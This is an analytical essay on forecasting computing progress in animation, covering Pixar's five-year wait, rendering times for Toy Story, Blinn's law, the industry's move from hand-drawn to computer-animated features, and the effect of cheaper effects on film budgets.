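We can roughly check this estimate against the computing that *Toy Story* used. According to a Sun Microsystems press release, which amp (1995), in *toy story*, reposted to a mailing list, the final rendering took 800,000 computer hours, and each of Pixar's 300 processors was equivalent to about one Cray-1. If those are processor hours, 100 Cray-1s would have needed 8,000 hours each, or 11 months. Sun was advertising its workstations, so the comparison with a Cray may be generous. Even so, the estimate of 100 machines running for about a year was very good, given that nobody had written the film yet.

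Pixar acted on a calculation that Smith made a few years later. A large Japanese company wanted to sponsor a feature about Monkey, the hero of the Chinese classic *Journey to the West*. The group had a story treatment and a marketing survey, and John Lasseter, its young animator, had drawn studies of the hero. When Smith worked out the costs for the contract, he found that computing the film would be too expensive and far too slow. According to his web page *Pixar Myth No. 3*, this was the first time he had run the numbers "very seriously". He backed out of the deal just as Pixar was separating from Lucasfilm in 1986.

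Smith says they were a factor of ten short of affordable computing, so they had to wait five years. This fits Catmull's earlier figure surprisingly well. If a film needed 100 Cray-1s in about 1981 and a rich studio could afford one, the gap would have shrunk to tenfold by 1986 and closed in 1991. Disney approached Pixar about a feature in 1991, "almost right on cue", as Smith told the podcast host Sean Carroll.

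The five-year forecast covered only the time until production started. *Toy Story* took another four years to make, so anyone who took it as a forecast of the release date would have been four years early. Those four years also helped with the rendering, because at Smith's rate of improvement, computers in 1995 were about six times better than the ones his forecast depended on.

### How much of this is hindsight?

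In *Pixar History Revisited*, Smith complains that journalists rely on interviews with people who contradict one another and have agendas, when written records could often settle the matter. He has such records for the Disney deal, including an itinerary for a meeting at Disney dated 9 January 1991 and a 12-page treatment of *Toy Story* from the same year. He cites nothing similar for the five-year forecast, which rests on his own accounts from 2010 onwards.

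Smith's memory for dates isn't perfect, either. When Carroll asked him what year Disney made its offer, he first said 1984 or 1985, then reasoned from Pixar's founding that it must have been 1991. People who work out dates like this can easily make a story neater without meaning to.

Pixar's behaviour in 1986 supports the main claim. The founders walked away from a willing sponsor, then wrote a business plan for a company that would sell computers, even though both wanted to make films and neither had run a hardware business. They clearly believed a feature film was still years away, but it is less certain that they had settled on five years rather than "several".

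The other weak point is Disney's arrival on schedule. Smith says that Disney approached Pixar, but Henne and colleagues, writing as Pixar employees in 1996, report that by 1991 Pixar felt ready for a larger project and looked to Disney to support a television special, which grew into a feature. If Pixar went looking for a partner once it had calculated that computers were ready, the forecast partly brought about its own success. The forecast would still be useful, but the timing of the deal would be weaker evidence that it was accurate.

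Disney also had its own reasons to be interested by then. Catmull and Smith had visited Disney almost every year since the mid-1970s without success. Then new managers took over, Pixar built Disney a system for colouring drawings by computer, and Lasseter's short film *Tin Toy* won an Academy Award. Disney could have been ready two years earlier or later without any change in the price of computers.

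More than computing power was missing in 1986. Catmull says that modelling, animation and simulation were all unsolved when his group decided against a Cray. One example is motion blur. A film camera blurs anything that moves while its shutter is open, and computer animation jitters without that blur. Smith told Spicer that the group could never have made its films without an efficient way to reproduce the effect. Cheaper processors would not have provided one. In 1998 Smith still expected faster machines to fix some problems, such as crude video games, but not others, such as controlling a lifelike human character, which he expected actors to do.

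Pixar's founders knew roughly how long they would have to wait, but the wait was still expensive. By Smith's count, 45 potential backers turned Pixar down before Steve Jobs invested, and his investment grew from $10 million to about $50 million as the company kept running out of money. Its main product, the Pixar Image Computer, processed the red, green, blue and transparency values of a picture in parallel, which made it about four times faster. At Smith's rate, a fourfold lead lasts three years. Ordinary workstations did overtake the machine, so the trend the founders were waiting for also ruined the business that was supposed to support them in the meantime.

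### *Toy Story*, rendered twice

Pixar rendered *Toy Story* again in 2009 for a 3D release, so Smith's rule can be tested on the same film. TechRadar's *Pixar* reports that a frame took four hours to render in 1995 and about four minutes in 2009. It also puts the total time on a single processor at 53 years for the original and 324 days for the new version. Both pairs of figures imply a 60-fold gain. Smith's rule predicts a gain of 10^(14/5), or about 630-fold, over those 14 years.

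The original time is in dispute, because Smith wrote in 1998 that the frames took an average of seven hours. Sun's press release supports both figures. It reports 800,000 computer hours, which is seven hours for each of the 114,000 frames. But it also states that one processor would have needed 43 years, which is only 3.3 hours a frame.

Perhaps the larger total includes frames that Pixar had to render more than once, and the smaller one counts each frame only once. The unit could also be part of the problem. *toy story story*, a magazine report from the time, gives the 800,000 in "machine-hours", and each of Pixar's 117 machines had two or four processors. If that unit is right, each frame took about 18 processor hours.

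The published ranges for rendering times are consistent with an average of either four or seven hours a frame. Sun gave two to 13 hours, SFO Museum's *Toy Story at Twenty* gives three to 24, and TechRadar's *25 years of magic* gives up to 30. It seems best to keep both averages, and the rule fails with either one.

| | Gain, 1995 to 2009 | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's rule | 630-fold | 5 |
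| Smith's slower version | 140-fold | 6.5 |
| Measured, from seven hours | 105-fold | 6.9 |
| Measured, from four hours | 60-fold | 7.9 |

In 1998, Smith mentioned a slower rate but decided to ignore it. He had heard that doubling might come to take two years instead of 18 months, which means a tenfold gain would take about 6.5 years. The example of *Toy Story* suggests that he should have taken the slower rate more seriously.

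These figures may understate the improvement. A 3D film needs a separate picture for each eye, so if the four minutes covered both, the gain was twice as large. The figures also measure the speed of one processor and leave out its price. If a processor in 2009 cost a fifth as much as one in 1995, the computing cost of a frame fell five times further than its rendering time. Pixar's decision in 1986 was about cost, so the comparison doesn't refute that forecast, but it does show that applying "everything good about computers" to any particular thing is risky.

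### Tom Duff's answer to Nvidia

In 2000 the chip maker Nvidia launched the GeForce2 graphics card. Nvidia's president, Jen-Hsun Huang, described it as a major step towards "Pixar-level animation" in real time. Tom Duff, a programmer at Pixar, wrote a scornful reply. The fullest copy of it is in a reader's comment under b0ris's *GeForce3*, a 2001 discussion on the website Slashdot.

Duff guessed that Pixar's 1,000 or so processors could render all of *Toy Story 2* in about 50 days. That is 1.2 million processor hours for a film of 1.5 hours, so rendering was 800,000 times slower than real time. At Smith's rate, closing the gap takes

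5 × log₁₀(800,000) = 29.5 years

which leads to late 2029. Huang had promised only a step, and the same arithmetic gives its size. The new card was twice as fast as the previous one, and a doubling is worth 1.5 years, or about 5% of the way.

Duff himself forecast a shorter wait. He used the same rate of ten times every five years, but allowed for the sake of argument that Nvidia's hardware might already be 80 times as powerful as one of Pixar's processors. That cut the gap to a factor of 10,000 and the wait to 20 years, which put the date at 2020. *ATI's Radeon 9700 vs NVIDIA's NV30* has a shorter extract that includes the 800,000 figure but not Duff's date.

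He also objected that the data could not be moved fast enough. Each frame's scene description took up between 500 megabytes and a gigabyte. Reading even 500 megabytes 24 times a second required 96 gigabits per second, far more than he thought a graphics card's connection to the computer could carry.

Pixar now provides the best evidence for judging Duff's forecasts. By 2013 it was testing an Nvidia card that the public could not yet buy, and a Pixar manager told TechRadar that artists who had mostly looked at wireframes could now see interactive previews close to the final picture. VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) describes a new version of Pixar's renderer that uses graphics chips for final frames as well. A supervisor says that artists can see full frames "almost in real time" once a shot is in memory. The newest Nvidia chips have enough memory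 for 99% of Pixar's shots. This largely removes Duff's second objection, since a scene that stays in the card's memory does not have to be sent to the card again for every frame.

"Almost in real time" is a vague phrase from a company that sells the renderer, and one of the company's managers admits that there is often "hand-waving" about rendering times. But the *Toy Story 5* shots are much more complicated than anything in *Toy Story 2*, so hardware that can render them almost in real time should easily render the older film in real time.

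The 2009 version of *Toy Story* provides a rough check on Duff's forecast of 2020. At four minutes a frame, it rendered 5,760 times slower than real time on one processor. Ordinary processors alone would have closed that gap in 2028 at Smith's rate, or in 2039 at the slower of the two measured rates. If graphics chips have the 80-fold advantage Duff gave them, the dates become 2018 and 2024. His forecast was therefore probably right to within a few years, although a strict test would require rendering *Toy Story 2*'s original scenes at 24 frames a second, and no one appears to have recorded doing so. Smith's rule alone gives 29.5 years, which looks too pessimistic because it does not account for the switch to a different kind of chip.

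### Why a frame still takes hours

Duff also predicted that in 20 years Pixar would not be "even remotely interested" in images like those of *Toy Story 2*, and that he would be on his porch laughing at the same press release. People in computer graphics call the idea behind this prediction Blinn's law, after Jim Blinn, who animated the Voyager space probes' planetary flybys. It holds that as computers get faster, the time needed to render a frame stays about the same, because artists use the extra speed to make more complicated pictures.

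The figures fit the law quite well. The Reyes picture of 1987 took about six and a half hours. *Toy Story* (1995) took four or seven hours a frame, and Duff's guess for *Toy Story 2* (1999) works out to a little over nine. At Smith's rate, computers improved about 250-fold from 1987 to 1999, yet the time per frame hardly changed. Pixar also went from 300 processors to about 1,000 between the two films, so its total use of computing grew even faster than the law implies.

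A participant in the Slashdot discussion who worked with a studio's rendering machines described the same thing from experience. He wrote that artists always wanted more realism, so complexity rose as the machines got faster and rendering times stayed the same, which he called job security.

Computer Graphics World's *Toy Story* lists 366 objects in the first *Toy Story* film, 1,200 models in the second and 3,000 in the third, which came out in 2010. TechRadar reports that Sulley had one million hairs in *Monsters, Inc.* and five million in *Monsters University*. An eightfold increase in models over 15 years could use up only a small part of a thousandfold improvement in computers, or even of the smaller gain measured on *Toy Story*. Most of the rest probably went into more detailed models and more realistic lighting.

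Blinn's law changes the waiting-time formula. If the work in each frame grows by a factor of g a year while computers improve by r, the time per frame falls only by r/g, and the wait becomes

T = log(G) / (log(r) − log(g))

Suppose a studio wants its frames to render ten times faster, but its scenes double in complexity every five years. The wait is then just over seven years, compared with five if complexity stayed constant. If complexity grows as fast as computer speed, g equals r, the denominator is zero, and the studio never reaches its target.

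The formula therefore works best for a fixed target. Pixar had one in 1986, when it wanted to make a film of roughly the quality it could already imagine, at a price a studio would pay. The target of "Pixar-level animation" in real time kept changing because Pixar kept improving its animation. Duff could predict a date for it only by choosing *Toy Story 2* as the standard.

Pixar has kept making its scenes more complex. *Toy Story 5* includes scenes with 50 Buzz Lightyears and 50 toy horses, and the first shots to contain all 100 characters crashed the software and the computers.

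## The change from hand-drawn to computer-animated features

American animation studios replaced hand-drawn features with computer-animated ones, whereas live-action film-makers mostly added CGI to what they were already doing. Nearly every film the animation studios released clearly belongs to one method or the other, so we can count the change year by year. In 1995 hand-drawn films outnumbered computer-animated ones by three to one. In 2012 the studios released seven computer-animated features and no hand-drawn ones.

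### Disney digitised the painting first

For most of the twentieth century, studios copied each animator's drawing onto a transparent sheet called a cel, painted it, laid it over a painted background and photographed the result. Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital* recounts that Disney hired Pixar in 1986 to help replace every step after the drawing. The resulting Computer Animation Production System (CAPS) cost $10 million, according to Den of Geek's article *The Rescuers Down Under*. Animators still drew on paper, but other staff then scanned the drawings, coloured them on a computer and combined them with the backgrounds. Disney tried CAPS on one shot of *The Little Mermaid* (1989), made all of *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) with it, and never used cels for a feature again.

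This partial step could come first because CAPS handled flat pictures and did not need the 3D modelling and rendering that made a fully computer-animated feature too expensive in 1986. Catmull and Smith had been proposing something like it to Disney for years, so by then the delay was mostly due to a lack of interested managers.

It also gave artists things they wanted, such as a separate set of colours for each scene. Previously, an entire film had perhaps nine sets. Multiplane shots, which create depth by placing layers of artwork at different distances from the camera, became routine. *The Little Mermaid* had three to five and *The Lion King* (1994) had hundreds.

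Animators had little reason to resist, since their work hardly changed. In replies to readers, Animation Obsessive point out that Disney's animators still drew on paper for *Home on the Range* (2004), and that veterans began to lose their jobs with the later move to full computer animation. Audiences had no chance to object because Disney kept CAPS secret. Managers feared that the public would think less of a film made with computers, so they made the CAPS team sign nondisclosure agreements. In the mid-1990s, Disney still claimed in a studio lobby display that it had made *Beauty and the Beast* with cels.

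Disney started *The Rescuers Down Under* before the software was finished. Colours varied from one workstation to the next, and the crew barely met the deadline. Peter Schneider, the executive responsible, later called starting early "a stupid decision" but also defended it as necessary.

It is doubtful that CAPS saved money. *The Arrival of Computer Animation The Rescuers Down Under* (2015) repeats the common claim that CAPS made films considerably cheaper. But a Disney member of the CAPS team said that films cost about as much as before, because artists kept thinking of new things to do with the tools. The team member was in a better position to know and had no obvious reason to play down the savings. Blinn's law describes the same pattern in rendering times.

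Other studios were slower to adopt digital colouring. Don Bluth, a former Disney animator who ran a rival studio, still used cels for *The Pebble and the Penguin* (1995) and first coloured a film digitally with *Anastasia* (1997).

### Counting the films

The counts below come from a public list of animated features shown in American cinemas. They cover films at least an hour long that had an American production company and earned at least $10 million worldwide. The earnings threshold is a proxy for wide release, because the list doesn't include the number of screens. This threshold also excludes some expensive failures, such as *Cats Don't Dance* (1997) and *Delgo* (2008).

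Films that mix techniques are classified by the one used for their leading characters. *Treasure Planet* therefore counts as hand-drawn despite its computer-made settings, and *Dinosaur* as computer-animated despite its filmed landscapes. The counts leave out stop motion, cutout animation, straight-to-video films, films with live actors in leading roles, and Japanese films that American companies dubbed.

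The last column shows computer-animated films' share of the combined earnings of hand-animated and computer-animated films in the United States and Canada. It uses a different source, the box-office site The Numbers (*Market Charts > Production Methods > Hand Animation* and *Market Charts > Production Methods > Digital Animation*).

| Year | Hand-drawn films | Computer-animated films | Computer share of films | Computer share of box office |
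|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 43% |
| 1996 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1997 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1998 | 4 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 1999 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 39% |
| 2000 | 6 | 1 | 14% | 39% |
| 2001 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 2002 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 39% |
| 2003 | 5 | 1 | 17% | 56% |
| 2004 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 85% |
| 2005 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 95% |
| 2006 | 1 | 12 | 92% | 95% |
| 2007 | 1 | 8 | 89% | 100% |
| 2008 | 0 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
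| 2009 | 1 | 8 | 89% | 91% |
| 2010 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 99% |
| 2011 | 1 | 11 | 92% | 90% |
| 2012 | 0 | 7 | 100% | 95% |

The box-office figure for 2007 is too high, because the site's hand-drawn total leaves out *The Simpsons Movie*.

A rough version of the logistic curve needs only two groups of years. From 1998 to 2000, studios released 4 computer-animated films and 14 hand-drawn ones, so the odds were 4/14, or 0.29. From 2004 to 2006 they released 20 and 4, which makes the odds 5. The odds grew 17.5-fold in the six years between the middles of the two periods, so

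k = ln(17.5)/6 = 0.48 per year

That gives a 10-to-90 time of 4.4/0.48, or about nine years. The odds reach even ln(5)/0.48 = 3.4 years before 2005, in late 2001.

A better fit uses all 18 years and chooses the k and t₀ that make the observed counts most probable. The result is

ln(s/(1 − s)) = 0.40 × (t − 2002.4)

**Computer animation reached majority use in about 2002, and the 10-to-90 time was 11 years**, from 1997 to 2008. These estimates rest on only 128 films, so the midpoint could plausibly lie anywhere from 2001 to 2004, and the 10-to-90 time anywhere from 8 to 17 years. The actual share rose much less smoothly than the curve. It passed one half in 2001, fell back for two years, and stayed above one half only from 2004.

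The choice of films affects the estimated speed of the change more than its estimated date. The Numbers counts every film that earned money in a year, including imports, re-releases and films left over from the year before. Applying the same two-period calculation to its counts gives a midpoint in late 2002 but a 10-to-90 time of 18 years.

Ticket sales shifted to computer animation a little earlier than the number of films did. In 2003 *Finding Nemo* took in $340 million in the United States and Canada, more than the 15 hand-drawn films on the site's list combined.

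The curve is much clearer now than it was at the time. An analyst who fitted it at the end of 2003, using the counts from 1995 onwards, would have estimated k at 0.05, which implies majority use in about 2020 and a 10-to-90 time of about 80 years. Computer-animated films became the majority in 2004 and remained so. A careful analyst would have noticed that nine years of such small counts were compatible with almost any speed of change, but still could not have predicted the change from the release counts alone.

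### The decisions behind the curve

Release counts were a poor guide because they reflected decisions made years earlier. *The Effects of Technological Change on the Quality and Variety of Information* (Waterman, 2004) quotes a Sony executive's rule of thumb that a hand-drawn feature took four years to make and a computer-animated one took three. On that basis, work on most of the eight hand-drawn films released in 2002 began in about 1998.

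Making hand-drawn features was still a reasonable choice in 1998. *Toy Story* had earned $374 million worldwide on a budget of $30 million, but it was a single film from an unusual company. Hand-drawn films were still doing well. That year *Mulan* earned $304 million and *The Prince of Egypt* earned $219 million.

*The Prince of Egypt* came from DreamWorks, a new studio whose founders were committed to hand-drawn animation and were paying heavily to hire Disney's animators. According to Film Stories' *How Hollywood movie studios abandoned hand drawn animation at speed*, the film was supposed to be the studio's first animated release. But DreamWorks brought forward *Antz*, a computer-animated film made by a separate company called PDI, to release it before Pixar's *A Bug's Life*. Both insect films succeeded, so the first three computer-animated features were all hits, including one made without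 Pixar.

Then several expensive hand-drawn films failed:

| Film | Studio | Budget | Worldwide box office |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Iron Giant* (1999) | Warner Bros. | $50 million | $31 million |
| *The Road to El Dorado* (2000) | DreamWorks | $95 million | $76 million |
| *Titan A.E.* (2000) | Fox | $75 million | $37 million |
| *Treasure Planet* (2002) | Disney | $140 million | $110 million |

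A studio keeps only part of a film's ticket sales, so the losses were larger than they appear here. Fox closed its hand-drawn studio in 2000 and in 2002 released *Ice Age*, a computer-animated film that cost $59 million and grossed $383 million. DreamWorks had made *Shrek* with PDI for at most $60 million, and the film grossed $484 million. DreamWorks gave up hand-drawn features after *Sinbad* in 2003.

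Disney closed its hand-drawn department in 2004, after *Home on the Range*. History of CG's *People Behind the Pixels* attributes the closure to a belief that the public wanted only 3D films. The studio scrapped the scanning cameras and ordered staff to get rid of the animators' desks.

In 2006 Disney bought Pixar and put Catmull and Lasseter in charge of its own animation studio, where they revived hand-drawn features. John Musker, co-director of *The Princess and the Frog* (2009), told Film Stories that the crew weren't sure they had enough desks to make the film. But a manager, Chris Hibler, had hidden some of the old desks. Disney no longer had CAPS, so it used commercial software.

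*The Princess and the Frog* earned $267 million on a budget of $105 million, less than Disney wanted. It still earned more relative to its budget than Disney's computer-animated *Tangled* (2010), 2.5 times compared with 2.3. But *Tangled* earned far more in total, $592 million, and executives may have cared more about that. After *Winnie the Pooh* (2011), which earned $50 million, Disney again stopped making hand-drawn features.

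### Cost, taste or story?

Waterman found that computer-animated films released from 1998 to 2002 cost nearly twice as much on average as hand-drawn ones, so actual savings can't explain the change. Studios did expect computer animation to be cheaper, which may have influenced some decisions.

Audience taste is a better explanation. By Waterman's figures, computer-animated films in those five years earned an average of $140 million at the American box office, compared with $50 million for hand-drawn films. Computer-animated films earned $1.55 per dollar of budget, and hand-drawn films earned $1.06.

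However, most of the decline in returns on hand-drawn films came before they faced much competition from computer-animated ones. Waterman's yearly figures imply that hand-drawn films earned about $2.50 per dollar of budget from 1988 to 1994, but only $1.20 in 1996 and 1997, when no new computer-animated features came out. Waterman notes that Warner Bros., Paramount and DreamWorks were challenging Disney in those years, and trade reporters blamed this competition for driving up animators' pay. Hand-drawn animation was therefore a much worse business by 1998, for reasons that had little to do with computers.

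Comparing films from the same company removes some of the differences in management and marketing. Nickelodeon released the hand-drawn *Rugrats in Paris* in 2000 and the computer-animated *Jimmy Neutron* in 2001, and each cost $30 million and earned $103 million. The comparison probably understates the appeal of computer animation, since *Rugrats in Paris* was a sequel based on an established series. DreamWorks's four hand-drawn features averaged about $125 million worldwide, less than its computer-animated *Antz* and about a quarter of what *Shrek*, also computer-animated, earned.

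Genre mattered too. Three of the best-known hand-drawn disappointments, *Titan A.E.*, *Atlantis* and *Treasure Planet*, were science-fiction adventures, while the computer-animated hits *Shrek* and *Ice Age* were comedies. *Final Fantasy* (2001), a computer-animated science-fiction film, earned only $85 million on a budget of $137 million. The hand-drawn comedy *Lilo & Stitch* (2002) earned $273 million on a budget of $80 million, and *The Simpsons Movie* (2007) earned $536 million on $75 million.

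Story quality is harder to test because there is no good measure of it that is independent of success. Pixar told stories well and worked only with computers, so part of the apparent advantage of computer animation must be an advantage of Pixar. But a good story did not always make a hand-drawn film succeed. Film Stories ranks *The Iron Giant* among the best animated films Hollywood has made in 30 years, and blames its failure on Warner's marketing.

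Audiences probably preferred computer animation, at least while it was new. But the preference seems to have been weaker than executives believed, since hand-drawn comedies with popular characters kept making money. Executives saw *Shrek* succeed and *Treasure Planet* fail, and the most visible difference between the two films was the technique. After the studios closed their hand-drawn departments, they made almost no new hand-drawn films, so executives had little new evidence that could have corrected their view.

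### Where studios kept drawing

Even in America, the change was less complete outside the cinema. A student project from Macaulay Honors College describes television as still dominated by 2D animation. That is a weak source, but the film counts are consistent with it. The table lists six more American hand-drawn features after *Home on the Range*. Five of them used characters audiences already knew as drawings: SpongeBob, Curious George, the Simpsons and, twice, Winnie the Pooh. Changing how these characters looked risked losing part of what people were paying to see. Only *The Princess and the Frog* had a new cast.

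Stop motion, an even older method, also survived. In 2012 American cinemas showed *ParaNorman*, *Frankenweenie* and *The Pirates!*, all from major distributors.

Japan is the most important exception. American cinemas showed about 40 Japanese animated features from 2000 to 2012, and only two of them, *Appleseed* and *Vexille*, were computer-animated. Imported films are not a random sample of what Japan produced, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a ratio that extreme. Japanese studios still used computers. According to Animation Obsessive, Studio Ghibli, the best known of them, adopted a computer pipeline in the 1990s for films such as *Princess Mononoke*, but it kept drawing by hand, as Disney did with CAPS.

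Money was probably a major reason for this. *Spirited Away* cost about $15 million and earned $383 million, so its makers did not have the problem of an American studio whose $140 million film had just earned $110 million.

Japan is the exception to this change, but box-office statistics can easily hide it. In every year from 2013 to 2025, the highest-earning hand-drawn film on The Numbers' American chart was Japanese. Yet the site's 2025 digital animation chart includes the Japanese film *Demon Slayer*, whose characters are largely drawn. That film took $134 million in America in 2025, about nine times as much as all the films the site classed as hand-drawn combined.

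The American curve therefore levels off near 100% only because of how we defined the market. Adding the four Japanese features that American cinemas showed in 2012 would cut the computer-animated share that year from 100% to 64%. The 11-year figure comes from a handful of American companies that competed for the same family audience, hired from the same pool of animators and copied one another's hits. Most Japanese studios kept drawing by hand, although they could buy the same computers and see the same films.

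## What computer graphics did to budgets and jobs

American studio executives expected computer animation to save money, and George Lucas expected even larger savings in live-action film. Any given picture did become much cheaper to make, but studios mostly spent the savings on more and better pictures, so budgets rose. Film crews also grew, but this did little to help the animators and technicians whose skills the studios no longer needed.

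### The savings film-makers expected

Penny Finkelman Cox, the Sony executive whom Waterman quotes on production times, also compared staff and costs in 2002. A hand-drawn feature needed 400 artists for four years and cost about $150 million. A computer-animated one needed half as many artists for three years and cost about $80 million. Artists' labour therefore fell 63%, from 1,600 artist-years to 600, but the total cost fell only 47%. The total cost per artist-year rose from $94,000 to $133,000, presumably because of computers, programmers and higher pay.

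Lucas made bolder claims. At an April 1993 press conference to promote the new computers at his effects company, ILM, he said that digital methods would cut production costs by as much as 90%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Force Is Still With Him*. As evidence, he said that his television series *The Young Indiana Jones Chronicles* cost a tenth as much as comparable shows. The producer Jeffrey Katzenberg later gave a similar figure for AI in animation.

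Two years later, in the Los Angeles Times' *George Lucas and Film's Tech Revolution*, Lucas talked of making ten times as many effects for half the cost, which would cut the cost of each effect 20-fold. In the same article, Lucasfilm's president hoped that three new *Star Wars* films would together cost "very little more" than one blockbuster, at a time when big action films routinely cost over $100 million. A 1996 magazine profile, also titled *The Force Is Still With Him*, reported that Lucas expected each film to cost less than $60 million. That figure is less certain than the others because the profile survives as an unsigned copy.

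His confidence came from television. In an interview published by the American Society of Cinematographers, Lucas recalled wanting a couple of hundred effects shots in each episode for under $50,000, or about $250 a shot. Film had about seven times the resolution of video, which he said made the work roughly ten times as expensive. At those rates, 2,000 film shots would cost $5 million, so a $60 million *Star Wars* must have seemed feasible.

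*The Phantom Menace* (1999) cost $115 million, according to Salon's *The biggest indie film ever made* (1999), and had nearly 2,000 effects shots, according to SIGGRAPH's *Star Wars Episode 1* (1999). In *Animating The Phantom Menace with ILM's Rob Coleman*, Coleman, who supervised the animation, says *Men in Black* (1997) had 200. By that comparison, Lucas got his tenfold increase, and the price of an effect had clearly fallen a long way. He had expected to save half the money, but he spent about as much as other producers did on a big action film.

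Some of his savings were real but small. For the next film in the series he used digital cameras, and *Lucas Says Digital Movies Will Arrive Faster Than Believed* (2000) reports that he spent about $15,000 on videotape instead of $2.5 million on film stock and processing. This cut that expense by over 99%, but saved only about 2% of the $115 million budget. Cheap cameras mattered more to small productions. Waterman cites a comparison of two hypothetical budgets for the same film, in which cameras, film stock and laboratory work took up 2.3% of the $79 million budget and 5.3% of the $5 million one.

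### What the films cost

Cox's figure for computer-animated features was accurate. The 13 that Waterman lists from 1998 to 2002 cost an average of $90 million, or $81 million without Disney's *Dinosaur*, which cost $200 million. Her figure for hand-drawn films was too high. They cost $47 million on average, and even the four expensive failures that helped to end hand-drawn production, from *The Iron Giant* to *Treasure Planet*, averaged $90 million. Switching to computer animation would have saved a studio little or nothing if it had been making ambitious hand-drawn films, and would have raised its costs if it had been making ordinary ones.

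The table converts published budgets to 2025 dollars using the American consumer price index.

| Film | Published budget | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer-animated** | | |
| *Toy Story* (1995) | $30 million | $65 million |
| *Toy Story 2* (1999) | $90 million | $175 million |
| *Monsters, Inc.* (2001) | $115 million | $210 million |
| *Toy Story 3* (2010) | $200 million | $295 million |
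| *Toy Story 4* (2019) | $200 million | $250 million |
| *Zootopia 2* (2025) | $150 million | $150 million |
| **Live action with effects** | | |
| *Independence Day* (1996) | $75 million | $155 million |
| *Titanic* (1997) | $200 million | $400 million |
| *The Phantom Menace* (1999) | $115 million | $220 million |
| *Avatar* (2009) | $237 million | $355 million |
| *Avengers: Infinity War* and *Endgame* (2018–19), average | $338 million | $430 million |
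| *Avatar: Fire and Ash* (2025) | $400 million | $400 million |

These are prominent films, not a random sample, and the figures are approximate. The film-industry researcher Stephen Follows found in *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore* that blockbusters cost on average 12.5% more than the public figures.

The budgets of the *Toy Story* films rose more than fourfold in real terms by 2010 and then fell a little. Budgets for the most expensive effects films show no clear increase after *Titanic*, but studios made many more films on that scale. Follows counts 60 Hollywood films costing over $100 million from 1995 to 2004 and 197 in the following decade. Inflation pushed some films over $100 million, but prices rose by only about a quarter between the midpoints of the two decades.

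Studios could also choose to spend less. *Despicable Me* cost $69 million, about a third as much as *Toy Story 3* from the same year, yet it earned over $540 million. Its producer, Illumination, had access to much the same computers as Pixar.

Estimates of the share of a film's budget spent on effects vary widely. The industry profile *Computer Animation Entertainment* puts digital work in the mid-2000s at up to half of a typical $150 million budget. But Follows, in *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, examined 107 budgets and found that all post-production, including editing and sound, took only 7% to 13%. He did not separate digital effects from the rest, and some large productions may record them elsewhere in the budget. A share of one half is probably realistic only for films with effects in most of their shots. Nobody seems to have published a consistent series showing how the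 share changed.

### How many effects a film contains

The number of effects shots is easier to find, though people count them differently. For *The Return of the King* (2003), Creative Bloq gives over 1,500, while Gizmodo's *The Star Wars Movies Have Lost the SFX Race* gives 400. The Gizmodo article gives 380 for the original *Star Wars* (1977) and cautions that directors may not agree on what an effects shot is.

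Counts of effects shots are probably more comparable within one series of films. VFX Voice's *How the Avengers Movies Impacted and United the World of Visual Effects* reports about 1,000 for *Iron Man* (2008), 2,623 for *Infinity War* and 2,496 for *Endgame*, about a two-and-a-half-fold increase in a decade or so. However, *Endgame* had only about 25% more effects shots than *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 20 years earlier.

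The number of effects shots stopped growing in the films that used the most because nearly all their shots already had effects. Computer Graphics World's *'Avengers: Endgame' A VFX Wonder* puts the film at roughly 2,700 shots, so about 93% contained effects. Lucas had already estimated 95% for *The Phantom Menace*, according to *George Lucas Is a Techie at Heart*. Other blockbusters still had some room for more effects shots. Fandom's *'Jurassic World: Fallen Kingdom' in Numbers* gives a little over 1,200 out of 1,800 shots for that 2018 film. Once nearly every shot has an effect, a director who wants more spectacle has to make each shot more elaborate, which the shot count doesn't measure.

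Prices per shot also vary between productions. *Godzilla Minus One* won the 2024 Academy Award for effects with 610 shots on a budget of $15 million (Webb, 2025, *The Indie VFX Revolution Is in Full Swing*). If the entire budget had gone on effects, each shot would have cost about $25,000. The same calculation for *Infinity War* and *Endgame* gives $132,000. These figures are upper limits, and the shots were not equally difficult, but a gap that large must partly reflect how the producers chose to work.

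### Why cheaper effects can raise a budget

Waterman explains the rising budgets with a deliberately silly film that consists only of explosions. More explosions always attract a larger audience, but each one adds less than the one before. Let R be the revenue from a film with one explosion, E the number of explosions, c the cost of each, and β a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly audiences respond. The producer's profit, once ticket prices are set at their best level, is

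profit = R × E^β − cE

The producer adds explosions until the next one would earn no more than it costs. That happens at

E = (βR/c)^(1/(1−β))

so total spending, cE, is proportional to c^(−β/(1−β)). The exponent is negative, which means that spending rises whenever explosions get cheaper. If β is 0.5, halving the cost quadruples the number of explosions and doubles the bill. Economists call demand like this elastic, because the quantity bought grows proportionally more than the price falls.

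Explosions actually come in whole numbers, and Waterman gives an example with R = $10,000 and β = 0.5:

| Explosion | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue it adds | $10,000 | $4,142 | $3,178 | $2,680 |

If explosions cost $6,000 each, the producer buys one. If the cost falls to $3,000, a second and third are also worth buying, and spending rises to $9,000. Better technology has an even larger effect. If explosions still cost $6,000 but computers make them look so good that they bring in twice as much revenue, the producer buys three and spends $18,000.

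In Waterman's formula, audiences never get tired of explosions, which largely guarantees this result. If a third explosion added nothing, the producer would buy two at either price. Spending would be $6,000 at $3,000 each, the same as before, but only $3,000 at $1,500 each. Waterman accepts that other formulas could give different results and that economists do not know which one fits entertainment.

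Competition can raise spending even if the total audience does not grow. Suppose two studios release films on the same weekend, and a big battle scene would take $30 million of ticket revenue from a rival film without one. If both films have one, the studios split the audience as before. When a battle costs $40 million, neither studio pays for it. When the cost drops to $20 million, each studio wants one whatever the other does, because it either gains $30 million or avoids losing $30 million. Both studios therefore buy the scene, and each ends up $20 million worse off than when battles were too expensive to be worth filming.

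In Waterman's own model of competing producers, which is less gloomy, cheaper explosions still raise spending on each film but leave the number of films unchanged. Improvements in quality reduce the number of films. American animation did not follow that pattern, as animated films rose from 2.1% of major releases in 1988–1997 to 5.9% in 1998–2002 while their average budgets also rose. The model assumes a fixed audience, so it leaves out the growing demand that probably drew in new studios.

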